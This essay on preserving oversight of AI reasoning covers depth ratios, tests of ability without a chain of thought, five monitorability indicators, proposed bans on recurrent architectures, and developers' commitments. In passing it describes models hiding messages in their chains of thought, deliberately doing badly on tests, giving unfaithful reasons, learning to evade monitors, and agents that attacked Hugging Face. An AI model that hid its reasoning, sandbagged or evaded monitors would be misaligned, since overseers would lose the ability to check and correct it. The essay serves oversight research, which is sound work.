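Redwood Research suggests that a company apply one published method to both its own model and an open model, then report the ratio of the two depths. Outsiders would learn little from a depth figure alone, since two careful counts for the same model, Gemma 3 1B, came to 4,490 and 1,954.

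Suppose a company uses the method that gives a depth of 4,490 for Gemma and gets 13,470 for its secret model, a ratio of 3. If the more thorough method shortens both circuits in the same proportion, the depths fall to 1,954 and 5,862, and the ratio is still 3. The public learns that the secret model is three times as deep as Gemma, but not whether it has more layers, runs them in loops or uses delta-rule layers.

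A company could understate the ratio by simplifying its own model's circuit more than Gemma's. Dividing 5,862 by 4,490, for example, gives only 1.3. The proposal therefore requires the same simplifications for both models. The ratio is still approximate, because these won't shrink different designs equally. But a 60-layer model that fed its vectors back for a thousand tokens would measure about 2,500 times Gemma's depth, a difference too large for any plausible counting error to hide.

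Jakub Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 already had this form, but it was of little use because GPT-4's depth is secret.

A low ratio doesn't rule out every kind of hidden communication. Agents could pass each other parts of their KV caches while adding hardly any depth, so under the proposal, companies would separately describe how their agents communicate and store memories. A company could also train a shallow model on text that a deeply recurrent model wrote. The shallow model might pick up skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose when they use deep models in this way.

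### Testing ability and monitoring directly

Depth sets an upper limit on hidden reasoning, but models use little of the depth they have. The proposal's alternative is to compare a model's capabilities without a chain of thought with its overall capabilities. Both scores would use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

Suppose earlier models gained one point without a chain of thought for every two points they gained overall. A new design that adds six points overall should add about three without a chain of thought. If it adds eight points without a chain of thought, the design has improved unwritten reasoning disproportionately.

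The same kind of test can support an argument that a model is safe to deploy. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes showing first that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it writes. The test in the first step overstates the model's unwritten ability if the model works through the problem in its answer, and understates it if the tester allows no filler tokens or the model deliberately does badly.

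Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose something to report for each:

| Condition | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| The model needs a chain of thought for complex reasoning | Raw chains of thought and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the chain of thought | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
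| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | The monitor's performance with actions only, chain of thought only, and both |

Davies and Bearman chose these indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as how informative it is and how willing companies would be to adopt it. Access to the chain of thought scored 22 out of 25. Details of the architecture scored 17, partly because companies guard their designs, but they included them anyway because a looped model may keep writing a chain of thought while depending on it less.

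### Three models that test the measures

Each measure would miss some models that another would catch:

| Model | Depth | Ability without a chain of thought, relative to overall ability | The five indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with delta-rule layers | Somewhat raised | Raised, if the test includes long tracking tasks | Architecture details reveal the recurrent layers |
| Looped model with a shared cache | Very high, if counted over the whole text | Probably normal on standard tests | Architecture details reveal the shared cache |
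| Shallow model with garbled text | Low | Normal | Legibility is low |

The hybrid's depth alone doesn't show whether its recurrent layers can track anything. If one version of Kimi K3 limited the write strength b to 1 and another allowed b up to 2, they would have the same depth, but only the second could follow the shuffled cups exactly. A test without a chain of thought could distinguish them if it included long series of updates, but an index based mainly on knowledge and mathematics might not.

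The earlier example of a looped model with ten loops and five cache slots shows why depth has to be counted across the whole text. Counting one token at a time would give 40 layer-steps instead of 20,020. An overseer could calculate the larger figure before training. A standard test would not reveal the problem, because a model that answers immediately generates almost no tokens over which depth could build up. The model could also get a perfect legibility score by writing fluent text about something else.

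Paraphrasing, one of the faithfulness tests, might give a false positive on a looped model. The test rewords the chain of thought and checks whether accuracy falls, which would suggest that the original wording contained a code. But if the software processes the new wording in parallel, the model also loses whatever its later loops had passed back, so its accuracy could fall even if the text contained no code.

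The shallow model needs the text it writes, so it looks safe when judged by its depth or by its ability without a chain of thought. Reading its text would reveal the problem. Signs of it have already appeared in practice. In a report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, and Davies and Bearman presume it did so because the originals were hard to follow.

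Developers can also study a new architecture in more detail before relying on it. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a text diffusion model that does more of its computation in vectors than an ordinary language model does. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports that they now understand some of the ways the model reasons, but still find it harder to tell how it reaches an answer than with comparable models that write one token at a time. They recommend similar audits for other architectures that move computation into vectors.

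### A ban on expressive recurrence

The researcher who ran the toy Mamba experiment went further and proposed banning recurrent architectures whose channels interact, at least above a certain size, before they become competitive. A ban is easier to introduce while no company depends on the technology, and a size threshold would still allow small experiments such as Coconut on GPT-2.

For delta-rule models, that moment has passed. Their channels interact, and many leading open models use them. The proposed ban would prohibit those models even though a computer can merge their updates and their longer reasoning still has to pass through the layers or the text. Other simple wordings also fail:

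| What the ban covers | What it would catch needlessly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| All recurrent layers | Mamba, which is only moderately deeper than a transformer | The full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds vectors back through ordinary layers |
| Recurrent layers with interacting channels | Delta-rule models | Looped transformers with a shared cache |
| Nonlinear recurrent layers | ParaRNN's networks, whose states three parallel iterations can reproduce | Coconut, which also uses ordinary layers |
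| Looped layers | Looped transformers with separate caches, which are like deeper ordinary ones | Reasoning in invented tokens |

A limit on depth would avoid most of these errors. If a regulator set the limit at 50,000 by Redwood Research's definition, every open model that reasons in text would pass, because none exceeds 17,000. At the projected growth of 1.22-fold a year, the deepest would take more than five years to reach the limit. The looped model with a shared cache and the 60-layer model with feedback would both exceed it. At 82 steps per layer, their depths over a thousand tokens would be about 1.6 million and 4.9 million.

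Developers could still dispute how to calculate the depth. Three parallel passes nearly reproduced the KV cache of the full-bandwidth transformer, so its developer might claim a depth of only three passes. Redwood Research lets a circuit differ from the real model in rounding, but not in ways that materially change its behaviour. Someone would have to decide whether agreement on 99.88% of next tokens meets that standard.

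A ban on all recurrence would rule out hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid, which can match a transformer with much less training data and need less memory on long texts. Banning only feedback from deep layers to shallow ones would sacrifice much less today, because the published gains from such feedback are a few points in models with at most 4 billion parameters.

The disadvantage of forgoing feedback could grow quickly if reinforcement learning taught large models to use it well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that feeding a model's own vectors back to it is attractive because the model no longer has to put each intermediate result into words and then interpret those words again. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a race for this kind of advantage. A company that gave up feedback while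 its competitors kept it would be at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to seek an agreement while the advantage is still small.

Even a perfectly drafted ban would not prevent some dangers. The researcher who proposed it concedes that a model needs little planning to hide a lie or notice a chance to copy itself elsewhere.

According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose that any developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that its models can be monitored as well as before. Their proposal would use commitments by developers, or possibly regulation, to protect transparent architectures.

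### Whether written reasoning is worth protecting

These proposals are justified only if written reasoning is a useful basis for oversight, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Schulz cites research in which models left out considerations that determined their answers or gave reasons unrelated to how they reached those answers. With enough reinforcement learning, models can learn to evade a monitor completely. On this view, regulators would be protecting a safeguard that gives a false sense of security.

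Schulz replies that a monitor doesn't need a complete or accurate record, as long as the model can't work out a dangerous plan without the monitor noticing, so made-up explanations for harmless answers don't matter. Tomek Korbak argues in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that researchers overstate the problem because they focus too much on tasks that models can do without a chain of thought. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say they believe their team's work has moved the field away from the idea that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

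Monitoring also seems useful in practice. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running, according to Davies and Bearman.

The reply works only as long as dangerous plans require more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, and that margin can shrink quickly. AISI estimates that the length of maths problem OpenAI's models can solve without a chain of thought grew more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Solving maths problems differs from planning an attack, but the increase is large enough that a safety argument based on last year's models may no longer hold.

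The main argument for protecting written reasoning is therefore that it has no good substitute. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concluded that it probably will unless developers act.

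Several changes in architecture could make AI systems harder to oversee. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that reasoning in hidden internal states would "severely weaken" current monitoring, though the experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace written reasoning. AI systems now store memories and send each other messages in text, but future ones might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

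Watching only a model's actions works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Simple probes are beginning to enter production, but more advanced tools for inspecting a model's internals remain experimental. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, thinks today's oversight can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, but that catching them may become much harder.

The report recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible and avoid training models against the most informative monitoring channels. It also recommends measuring what models can do in a single forward pass and forecasting how this will change. These measurements are useful for ordinary transformers but would miss the depth that a shared cache or feedback adds from token to token.

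### What developers have promised

Developers' statements about architecture are cautious. Pachocki told Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*) that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He had also signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*) points out that this paper asked developers to report changes of this kind.

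Davies and Bearman quote two other promises. Google DeepMind may give outsiders raw chains of thought "to bound latent capabilities" if this is proportionate to a specific safety check. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak. These promises leave the companies a lot of discretion, and none sets a limit on depth.

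Davies and Bearman audited the three companies and gave each full marks for reporting how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, and partial marks on the other four indicators. More access is possible, since some developers have already shared internal models and raw chains of thought with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms.

Disclosure doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Critics of the release included US senator Chris Van Hollen. Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. If OpenAI had already published the kind of policy Redwood Research proposes, outsiders could at least have compared the release with the company's own standard.
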